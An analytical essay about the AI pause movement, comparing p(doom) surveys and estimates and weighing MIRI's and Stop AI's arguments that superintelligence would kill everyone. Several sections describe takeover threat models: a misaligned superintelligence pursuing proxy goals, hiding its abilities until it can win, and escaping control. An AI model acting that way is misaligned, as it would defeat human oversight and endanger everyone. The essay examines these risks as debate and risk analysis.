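# Whether the Case for Pausing AI Needs Near-Certain Doom or Only a Moderate Risk

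## The groups that want a pause and the numbers they use

Campaigners who want governments to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Some believe that AI much more capable than people, built with present methods, would almost certainly kill everyone on Earth. Others put the risk at something like one in ten and still want a halt. Must a campaigner believe that doom is nearly certain before demanding a halt, or is a moderate risk enough?

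The halt would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the training of more capable ones. PauseAI, one of the largest groups in the movement, explains in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal and that its members did not regard models such as GPT-4 as a threat to human existence. They worry instead about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

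The worry is about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. One common method is to have people rate a model's answers and train the model toward the ones they rate well. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that humans would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If Anyone Builds It quotes the passage in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, its web page of statements by AI developers.

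People in this debate usually express the danger as a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate this number. People also define "doom" differently, some as literal extinction and others as something broader. The term became widely known in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more.

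Two such numbers may measure very different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from that month. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates or slows the technology. An early version of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* includes a warning about such differences. Its own definition of doom is broad enough to include an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population.

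### The groups

The movement grew out of an open letter in March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter warned of propaganda, job losses and loss of control over civilisation, but did not give a probability for any of them.

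Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that the letter asked for too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that did alignment research for many years before it began campaigning for a halt. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states the near-certain view.

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the open letter inspired the group's name and that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI has since become a network of national organisations that, by its own account, run their own campaigns. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded and runs one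 of them, PauseAI US. Its leaders hold that a risk well short of certainty justifies a halt.

The groups cooperate across this difference. PauseAI's British branch and ControlAI, a campaign group that concentrates on lobbying lawmakers, hosted a London launch party for Yudkowsky and Soares' book. The groups also fall out for reasons that have little to do with this difference. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, describes PauseAI US as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, went further in 2026 and disendorsed the American leadership in an email to supporters. The discussion in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* shows that the quarrel was about Elmore's public attacks on the character of people who work at AI companies or defend them.

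Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. The group wants a permanent ban. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out," and said the reason was that they were pushing for civil disobedience that would break the law. PauseAI gives the same reason for the break in a statement quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, saying its leadership did not allow the two men to carry out illegal direct actions. Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter, writes that he and Kirchner apparently bonded over the idea of civil resistance.

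None of these accounts mentions a disagreement about how likely doom is. Such a disagreement may still have played some part, since a person who expects to die has more reason to risk arrest. But Elmore herself was warning of extinction at the time. In a 2024 documentary that Goldman describes, she holds up a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI." Stop AI's dispute in November 2025 was more closely related to the risk of extinction. Morgan reports that Kirchner was apparently frustrated that a new leader had begun to talk about other harms. But the argument was about what to tell the public, and nobody seems to have disagreed about how likely extinction was.

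### Where the survey figures come from

PauseAI cites two sets of estimates for the likelihood of extinction in its FAQ. Among AI researchers in general, the mean estimate is about 14% and the median is 5%. Estimates from safety researchers, who work on preventing such outcomes, range from 2% to 97% and average 30%.

The general figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. For the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) did. Nearly all of them received a general question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, and each also received one of three questions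 about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
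| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

PauseAI's two numbers fit the 100-year question, but they also fit the "extremely bad" question in the 2022 survey, which had a mean of 14% and the same median of 5%. The older survey may well be the source, because the FAQ focuses on events of 2023 and the 2023 survey results weren't published until January 2024. This matters a little, because the mean on the "extremely bad" question fell from 14% to 9% within a year. PauseAI's current list of p(doom) values does use the 2023 survey, with medians of 5 to 10%.

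The last row of the table should worry anyone who relies on these numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the one in the second row, yet the respondents' answers were higher. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such wording effects and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

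AI researchers are also not practised forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI announced a large collection of AI-produced mathematics in October 2026. That error isn't direct evidence about extinction, but it means the respondents expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

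Critics more often object that worried people are more likely to answer a survey about AI risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, since they had no strong reason to seek out the survey.

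This is a much better defence of the median than of the mean, and PauseAI uses the mean in its public FAQ, where it asks readers whether they would board a plane with a 14% chance of crashing. A few very high answers can raise a mean considerably. About 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the subject. If, for illustration, this tenth averaged 50% and everybody else averaged 10%, the overall mean would be 14%. If people with that interest made up only 3% of the field, a representative sample would have a mean of about 11%, and its median would hardly change. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less.

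The 30% average for safety researchers is based on much less evidence. It probably comes from *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey with 44 respondents. The question was roughly how likely it is that the future will turn out drastically worse than it could have been because the world did too little technical safety research, which need not mean extinction. One commenter observed that the results were about the fourth highest of some 15 earlier estimates, and that people at MIRI gave much higher answers than everyone else. A handful of such answers noticeably shifts the average in a group of 44. PauseAI acknowledges that people who choose safety work probably do so because they already think the danger is real, and adds that people who choose to build AI probably lean the other way.

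### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, and the 2023 edition is still the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compared the 2023 results with the answers 241 language models gave to the same question. The models' answers are more a curiosity than new evidence, since the models learned from text that quoted these figures.

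The best recent evidence comes from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, whom Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues chose to make regular forecasts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Choosing the experts avoids some of the problems with volunteers, though the results still depend on who is chosen. In May and June 2026 the organisers asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and at 2% if it remains only a capable assistant.

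These figures are close to the older ones but measure something different. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is a much lower bar than extinction, so the same experts should give extinction a smaller probability. But the question leaves out a future in which AI takes permanent control and kills few people, which the 2023 survey counted. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* summarises a study of 272 experts with an even lower bar. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to make an outcome "catastrophic," so the study's probabilities do not belong in a list of p(doom) values.

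Estimates remain high among people who work professionally on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees of an invitation-only meeting for leaders in that field gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Self-selection can push estimates higher still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among attendees surveyed before a talk at Harvard University. The question was similar to the one that produced the 16.2% figure among AI researchers, but it asked about "unimpeded" AI development.

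Low estimates of AI risk may be no more neutral than high ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the AI experts surveyed, though highly skilled in machine learning, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. A low estimate from someone who has never considered the argument for danger is weak evidence against it, just as a high estimate from someone who took up AI safety work because the argument persuaded them is weak evidence for it. The surveys don't show which group is closer to the truth.

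Near-certainty is a minority view. Only one respondent in ten in the 2023 survey put even a 25% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. MIRI is the organisation best known for near-certainty, but its researchers use a moderate figure from the same survey to support a treaty. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That finding is conditional on the existence of machines that can outperform people at every task.

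## Risk if superintelligence is built and risk overall

Someone who puts p(doom) at 40% and someone who puts it at 95% may agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence would be. The first person may just be more hopeful that governments will stop it from being built. To tell, one has to ask both people to estimate the overall risk and the risk if superintelligence is built.

Conditional risk is the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. Overall risk is the probability of doom all told, counting the chance that people stop superintelligence, delay it or find a way to make it safe. Leaving aside other ways AI could cause doom, the two fit together like this:

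overall risk = P(someone builds superintelligence with present methods) × conditional risk

Suppose a campaigner thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would end in doom 95% of the time, and that there is a 42% chance that someone will build it that way. Her overall risk is 0.42 × 0.95, or about 40%. She could defend the title of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and also give a p(doom) of 40% without contradicting herself. If governments then signed a treaty that cut the chance of building it to 10%, her overall risk would drop to 9.5%, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

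The formula leaves out the dangers that weaker AI could help someone make a biological weapon and that a superintelligence built later with better methods could still go wrong. If the campaigner gives doom a 5% chance in the futures where nobody builds superintelligence with present methods, that adds 0.58 × 0.05, or about three percentage points, to the overall risk. This makes little difference for someone who assigns a high conditional risk.

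The formula implies that conditional risk can't be lower than overall risk, because the chance of building superintelligence is at most 100%. It also implies that overall risk can be very high only if both factors are very high. Axios reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his p(doom) at 99.99%. If that is his overall risk, he must be at least 99.99% sure that nobody will stop superintelligence from being built. That is very high confidence in a political prediction, so he may well have meant the conditional risk.

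### Meindertsma and Elmore

Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, seems to hold something like the campaigner's view. His p(doom) is 40%, and PauseAI explains on its list of p(doom) values that the other 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Most of his hope therefore comes from the chance that people will stop, and only a little from the chance that superintelligence will turn out well.

His conditional risk depends on what "largely" means. If pausing accounts for 58 of the 60 points, two points are left for superintelligence going well, and his conditional risk is 40 / (40 + 2), or 95%. If pausing accounts for 45 points, it is 73%. Even if pausing accounts for barely more than half, it is about 58%. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking why he wanted a pause, he said it was too dangerous to continue on the current path, which is also a statement about what happens if nobody changes course.

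In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said her p(doom) was "probably 50 to 60% now" and that she put 15 to 20% on "just us getting lucky somehow". A few minutes later, describing what she thought PauseAI US and MIRI had in common, she said a very bad result was "almost guaranteed" if people attempted superintelligence now.

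Those statements can be fitted together, but this is a reconstruction, because Elmore gave no such breakdown herself. The midpoints of her ranges are 55% for doom and 17.5% for luck, which leaves 27.5% unexplained. This reconstruction assumes that "getting lucky" means someone builds superintelligence with present methods and it turns out fine, and that the unexplained 27.5% covers futures in which nobody builds it that way. Her risk of doom if superintelligence is built with present methods is then 55 / (55 + 17.5), or about 76%. The ends of her ranges give 71% and 80%.

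A 76% risk is very high, but most people wouldn't call it "almost guaranteed". Some of the 17.5 percentage points she attributes to luck may be cases where superintelligence never arrives. She explained the luck by saying that we don't understand all the forces at play and that they might not add up to something really bad, which could cover many outcomes. But for the risk if superintelligence is built to reach 95%, only about 3 of those 17.5 points could be cases where it is built and goes well. She may also have counted more outcomes as "very bad" than as doom.

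She was probably speaking loosely. She introduced her estimate with "I don't truly think this way", and just before giving it she said that her reason for calling the risk intolerable was not that disaster was more likely than not, which is hard to square with a figure of 50 to 60%. Her numbers are therefore not very reliable. But if she puts the overall risk at 50% or more, she must put the risk if superintelligence is built at least that high. That is much closer to MIRI's view than to that of the median AI researcher, who gave 5%.

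### Christiano's many numbers

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method in which people rate a model's answers, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to "permanently lose control of it", in which case most people could die.

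This warning is about conditional risk, and on its own it makes him sound close to MIRI. But in a footnote he put the overall risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which alone would make him sound moderate. The two positions are consistent because superintelligence may not arrive within three years, and alignment may improve before it does. His warning is also milder than the book's title, because he expects a loss of control but says only that most people "could" die from it.

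He gave several more estimates in November, some in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto and others in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, and Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reported on the lectures.

| Occasion | Event | Time span | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
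| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| Lectures, November | AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Lectures, November | Normal life ends through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | None | "maybe 20 percent" |
| Podcast, November | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
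| Podcast, November | AI takeover | 1 year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | "significantly more" than 10% |

These six answers vary widely, mostly because they answer different questions. Going from one year to three nearly quadruples the September figure. Counting collateral damage gives about twice the risk of a takeover alone. Assuming that developers race ahead also raises the figure, because it excludes the futures in which they slow down.

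The increase in Christiano's estimate from 4% in September to roughly 10% in November is probably a real change of mind, since both figures are for one year and losing control irreversibly is much the same thing as a takeover. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

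Christiano's remarks on the podcast also imply a rough figure for the risk of takeover if superintelligence is built. He told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If the risk of takeover at full speed is well above 10% over the same year, and takeover requires superintelligence, then his estimate of the risk given superintelligence is well above 30%. Counting takeovers after the first year should raise it further. He also thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

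Journalists easily leave out these conditions. Wells reports that the coin flip covered three years and assumed the fastest possible development. Wilkins opens his article by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds we get over "the next year or so", which shortens the time span and drops the assumption, though he quotes the assumption further down. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The probability doesn't have to be above one half, though it sounds that way, because people die of many different things and the most likely cause can still be fairly unlikely.

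### Different questions, different answers

Such confusion is common enough that some people who worry about AI want to drop the term "p(doom)". King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed several things people mean by it: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds either artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence. King pointed out that people who disagree about the risk in the next 5 to 10 years may actually disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI, which is a separate question from how hard alignment is.

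A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* gave the example of someone who believes that current language models will never become AGI, but that whatever does will be hard to align. That person could give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100. A campaigner who heard only the first number would dismiss them as a sceptic.

The meaning of "doom" matters just as much. In one study listed by PauseAI, the same experts put the existential risk from AI at 3% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%. Similar estimates can also refer to different outcomes. Axios mentions Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% alongside the 25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Hinton was talking about human extinction and Amodei about things going "really, really badly".

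According to Wells, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a world in which AI systems are in charge and a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in the process, but he would call it a takeover even if everyone lived. A 50% risk of takeover is therefore not the same as a 50% risk of extinction. *Taboo P(doom)* observes that preventing extinction and preventing a loss of power may require different measures.

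The same post also mentions that some people may hear "p(doom)" as the probability that we are already doomed and can do nothing about it. On that reading, Meindertsma's 40% would be the chance that his campaign is pointless. But most of his hope for survival depends on the pause he is campaigning for.

### What they still disagree about

Clearing all this up would still leave a large disagreement about the risk if superintelligence is built. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

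*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical essay, puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6% overall, but gives an 80% chance that AI kills everyone if someone builds superintelligence, alignment fails, and no narrow escape scares people into shutting it down. The essay gives a 60% chance that a narrow escape would lead to a shutdown, so once misaligned superintelligence exists, the chance that it avoids a shutdown and kills everyone is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. The 2.6% estimate therefore implies only about an 8% chance that superintelligence is built and comes out misaligned.

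Part of that 8% could reflect doubt that anyone will build superintelligence. But even if the chance of building it were only 50%, the essay's conditional risk would be about 5%. Changing the definitions can't raise that to Elmore's 76% or MIRI's near-certainty. The gap comes mostly from disagreement about whether alignment is likely to work, the first question on Lawfare's list.

In a recent debate, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about both how soon the danger would arrive and how large the risk would be if superintelligence were built. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters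 that current AIs mostly seem nice. This second disagreement would remain even if they agreed on every date, because it is about conditional risk.

The other real disagreement is whether the argument for a pause should depend on the risk being high if superintelligence is built. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause, makes both a stronger and a weaker claim. In *AI risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) repeats that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, then adds in brackets that "at the very least" the risk is "uncomfortably high by most estimates". The second claim can still support a pause if a reader rejects the first, and Elmore's argument doesn't need the first.

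For other people, the decision depends on the size of the risk. In a discussion titled *What is the risk level above which you'd be OK with pausing AI?*, one commenter said they would accept a pause if the chance of doom were above one in three, but doubted that the absolute level of risk was the right thing to consider. Elmore's reconstructed 76% is well above that threshold, and the critical essay's figure is far below it.

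Whatever the threshold, a low overall risk can be a bad reason to reject a pause. Suppose a minister puts overall risk at 5% because she is confident that governments will halt AI development before it becomes dangerous. She can't use the 5% to argue that her own government needn't halt it, because the number is low only if governments act. Her decision whether to allow superintelligence affects the first factor in the formula, the probability that it is built, so she has to weigh the conditional risk.

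Yudkowsky advises against using p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discusses a question he would rather ask, which is what minimum policy someone thinks is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter fairly objected that every policy leaves some risk of extinction. But the question has an advantage over asking for a single number, because Meindertsma would have to mention the pause in his answer.

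## The case for a pause from near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They add in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they aren't exaggerating. The near-certainty case is the argument for a pause that starts from a conditional risk this close to 100%. It has four premises and a conclusion:

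1. People could build superintelligence soon.
2. Present methods cannot make it safe.
3. An unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone.
4. This is true no matter who builds it.
5. Therefore nobody may build it.

The authors don't claim complete certainty. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might still save the friend. In *The Problem*, which MIRI posted in February 2025, the organisation's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Their conditional risk must be at least that high.

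### What the premises claim

In early 2025, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. It expects AI to pass human level quickly because that has happened in narrower tasks such as Go, where AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. Developers can also give an AI ten times as many chips, which nobody can do for a brain, and AI can help with the research that improves AI. Lawfare's review of the book adds that nothing in physics limits machines to human intelligence.

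How soon superintelligence could arrive mainly affects how urgent a halt is. If it were fifty years away, it would be just as dangerous to build with present methods, but researchers would have fifty years to find better ones.

The case against present methods starts from the fact that developers don't write goals into an AI. They adjust an enormous set of numbers until its outputs score well, and they can't read its goals off the numbers afterwards. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. An AI trained to behave well could likewise pursue something that went together with good behaviour only during training.

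A commenter on *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top right corner. This shows that the problem is real, but also that researchers can catch it and could fix it by moving the cheese around during training.

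MIRI answers that nobody can run the equivalent test on a superintelligence. Developers need to know how it will behave once it could take over, but an AI that cannot yet take over may behave well simply because it has no better option. They would therefore have to get it right on the first attempt that matters. The critical essay replies that much of what developers learn from weaker AIs should carry over, especially if they can read an AI's thoughts and correct it as it gets smarter. That is a reasonable hope, but it is hard to see how either side could establish in advance how much would carry over.

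On this argument, an unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone even if it didn't hate people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. People use land, water and energy that the AI could put to other uses, and they might shut it down or build a rival. They could also die as a side effect, for instance if rapidly multiplying factories gave off enough heat to make the Earth uninhabitable. To show that an AI could win a conflict with humanity, MIRI asks readers to picture it as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal people. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, since experiments take time.

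MIRI also admits that it can't predict what a superintelligence would do. It says this is no reason to assume even odds, just as not knowing the result of a lottery doesn't give a ticket a 50% chance of winning. It argues that most of the things an AI might want would leave no room for people. MIRI therefore expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless something specific prevents it, which is the claim of extinction by default.

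*Are you just pessimistic?* illustrates the argument with a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone can invent stories in which this comes true, but it is far too specific to happen unless something powerful is steering towards it. AI developers are trying to steer towards an outcome in which people survive, so the comparison holds only if their methods fail, and it can't persuade anyone who thinks those methods work.

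If nobody's methods work, it doesn't matter whether the builder is a democracy, a dictatorship, a company or an army. MIRI writes that whoever builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) doesn't "have" it; instead, "the ASI has you". MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* concludes that the world does not need the "right" people to build it first.

This conclusion rules out building superintelligence, but a pause would also stop the training of systems well short of it. MIRI defends the broader restriction by arguing that nobody can predict the point of no return, and that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could win. If so, waiting for clear signs of danger would mean waiting too long. Someone who accepts all four premises but expects developers to notice the danger in time could instead support a conditional pause, which would begin only when a system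 reached a set level of measured danger.

### Ellen's argument that the long-run risk exceeds 99%

Stop AI has used a higher number than MIRI. In October 2024, before a planned blockade of OpenAI's entrance, the group said in a press release that the probability of AGI causing human extinction was above 99%. Its stated reason was that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something that leads to our extinction. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, admitted that this was a leap. Being unable to prove that AGI is safe doesn't make it 99% likely to cause extinction. Ellen therefore published a longer argument to fill in the missing steps.

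The argument starts from the fact that nobody can test an AGI before one exists, or model how a machine that keeps modifying itself will affect the whole world around it. Complex machines also fail from time to time, and Ellen expects an AGI's failures to build up towards something lethal if it keeps running for long enough. A control system might catch these failures, but it can correct only the effects it can detect and predict. Ellen holds that there are fundamental limits to how many effects any control system could track.

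The last step explains why the uncorrected effects would tend to kill people rather than be harmless. An AGI would run on hard materials such as silicon, and making and maintaining its parts requires temperatures and chemicals that people can't survive. The parts would vary, because factories never copy hardware perfectly and the software keeps learning. Variants that got themselves maintained and copied more often would become more common. Over time, Ellen argues, this selection would push the machines towards changing the environment to suit themselves, whatever goals their designers had given them.

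This argument differs from MIRI's. MIRI thinks people could in principle build a safe superintelligence, perhaps after several generations of research. Ellen thinks even an AGI with exactly the goals its makers wanted would eventually drive people extinct, which is why Stop AI's ban has no planned end. Ellen's figure also has no time span, and Ellen thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year. Ellen's higher figure is therefore not directly comparable to MIRI's 90%.

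Thomas Kwa thought the argument had some of the marks of crankery and asked why failures should build up. Semiconductor factories are complex automated systems, but their failures don't build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Kwa also doubted that an argument from selection could support 99% confidence, because people might be able to arrange incentives so that harmless AI systems spread more successfully than harmful ones, and because respected scientists have often been wrong about evolution.

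Ellen replied that factories are safe partly because they depend on people. Workers leave a plant that kills too many of them, and a chip factory relies on suppliers across much of the human economy, so a factory that poisoned everyone around it couldn't keep running. An AGI that could do every job needed to maintain itself wouldn't depend on people, so only its control system would keep them safe.

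The reply identifies a real difference between an AGI and a factory, but that difference removes only one of the two things that keep factories safe. Kwa had asked about the other, error correction. On that point Ellen relies on the limits of control, for which the evidence was thin. Ellen pointed to theorems such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can predict the behaviour of every possible program. But engineers don't need such a method, because they can choose to build programs they can check. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg was working on a mathematical model of Ellen's stronger claim, that no control system could contain an AGI, but had not yet produced one.

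Whether extinction is near-certain depends heavily on error correction. If an AGI has a constant 1% chance each year of causing a lethal failure, the probability of extinction passes 99% after about 460 years. But if the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value every year, as the system gets better at catching its own mistakes, the total probability stays below 10% however long the AGI runs. Ellen therefore needs to show both that failures will keep happening and that the yearly risk won't fall too fast.

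Another commenter raised roughly this objection, saying that an intelligent system would look for ways to reduce its own failures and could divide itself into separate agents, so that the others could stop any one that went wrong. Ellen answered that agents within one network of machines have no stable boundaries, and that their failures would not be independent because one agent could hijack another. That may be right, and it would make the risk harder to reduce, but it isn't enough to justify a 99% estimate of extinction.

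Ellen also makes a much simpler argument, that nobody should build AGI unless someone can show it would stay safe, or at least that its long-term risk is below some tiny threshold. Ellen calls this a precautionary argument, and it doesn't depend on accumulating failures, selection or the 99% figure. In its own proposal to governments, Stop AI uses the same reasoning to dismiss the hope that AGI will cure cancer or fix climate change, saying such benefits aren't worth having without proof that AGI will stay safe forever.

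Proof of permanent safety is too strict a standard, because no technology could meet it. Nobody can prove that a vaccine or a power station will never cause harm. With AI, the harm could be extinction, which is a good reason to ask for far stronger evidence than usual, but not proof. Ellen's alternative, a tiny risk threshold, is easier to defend because researchers could in principle meet it. It also puts the burden of proof on developers, so an opponent of a pause who refutes the 99% claim still has to show that the risk is small.

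### Why a race would have no winner

People who oppose a pause often say that a rival would carry on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government which took superintelligence seriously would also see how much power it offered, and would be too tempted to break a treaty. If the near-certainty case is correct, the winner of the race wouldn't gain that power, because it would die along with everyone else. Campaigners for a pause also wouldn't have to show that cures, wealth and longer lives are small benefits, because nobody would live to enjoy them.

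In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who expect countries to cheat on a ban are imagining a technology with a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to build it at those odds. But they think the real odds of extinction are far higher, and that leaders who understood this would want a treaty because they feared for their own lives. The concession is striking because 5% is also the median estimate among AI researchers.

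*The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a 2026 post, makes it possible to check how much near-certainty adds. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither built. In the post's model, a pause on both sides is worth zero, winning the race is worth W, and doom costs D. If q is the probability that the winner's AI causes doom, then building while the rival pauses is worth

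(1 − q) × W − q × D

This is negative whenever q is greater than W / (W + D). Above that threshold, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. The race becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers the stag if he can rely on the other.

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is only 10%. The post is partly an answer to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who had claimed that deterrence fails unless p(doom) is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold reaches 50% only if winning is as good as doom is bad. So a stable agreement does not require near-certain doom, at least between governments that dread extinction much more than they want to win.

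It does help when one side expects the other to build anyway. In that case the rival's AI may kill everyone whether or not the first side joins in, and joining gives it an even chance of being the winner. Compared with pausing, this is worth

½ × (1 − q) × (value of winning − value of losing)

The gain from racing is above zero unless doom is certain. At a risk of 10%, racing is worth 45% of the difference between winning and losing. At 95% it is worth 2.5%, which the cost of the race could easily cancel out. Near-certain doom therefore leaves very little incentive to race. The model assumes that only the winner's AI matters. The post's author notes in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing can be the better choice even when a rival is building and doom is less than certain.

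All of this depends on what governments believe. A president who thought the risk was 5% would have the same incentives even if the true risk were 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say it is an open question whether world leaders will be persuaded. If a country's leader isn't, they want an alliance of major powers that is willing to use force if necessary. That could work, but the country would then be stopped by the alliance's threat rather than by the danger of superintelligence.

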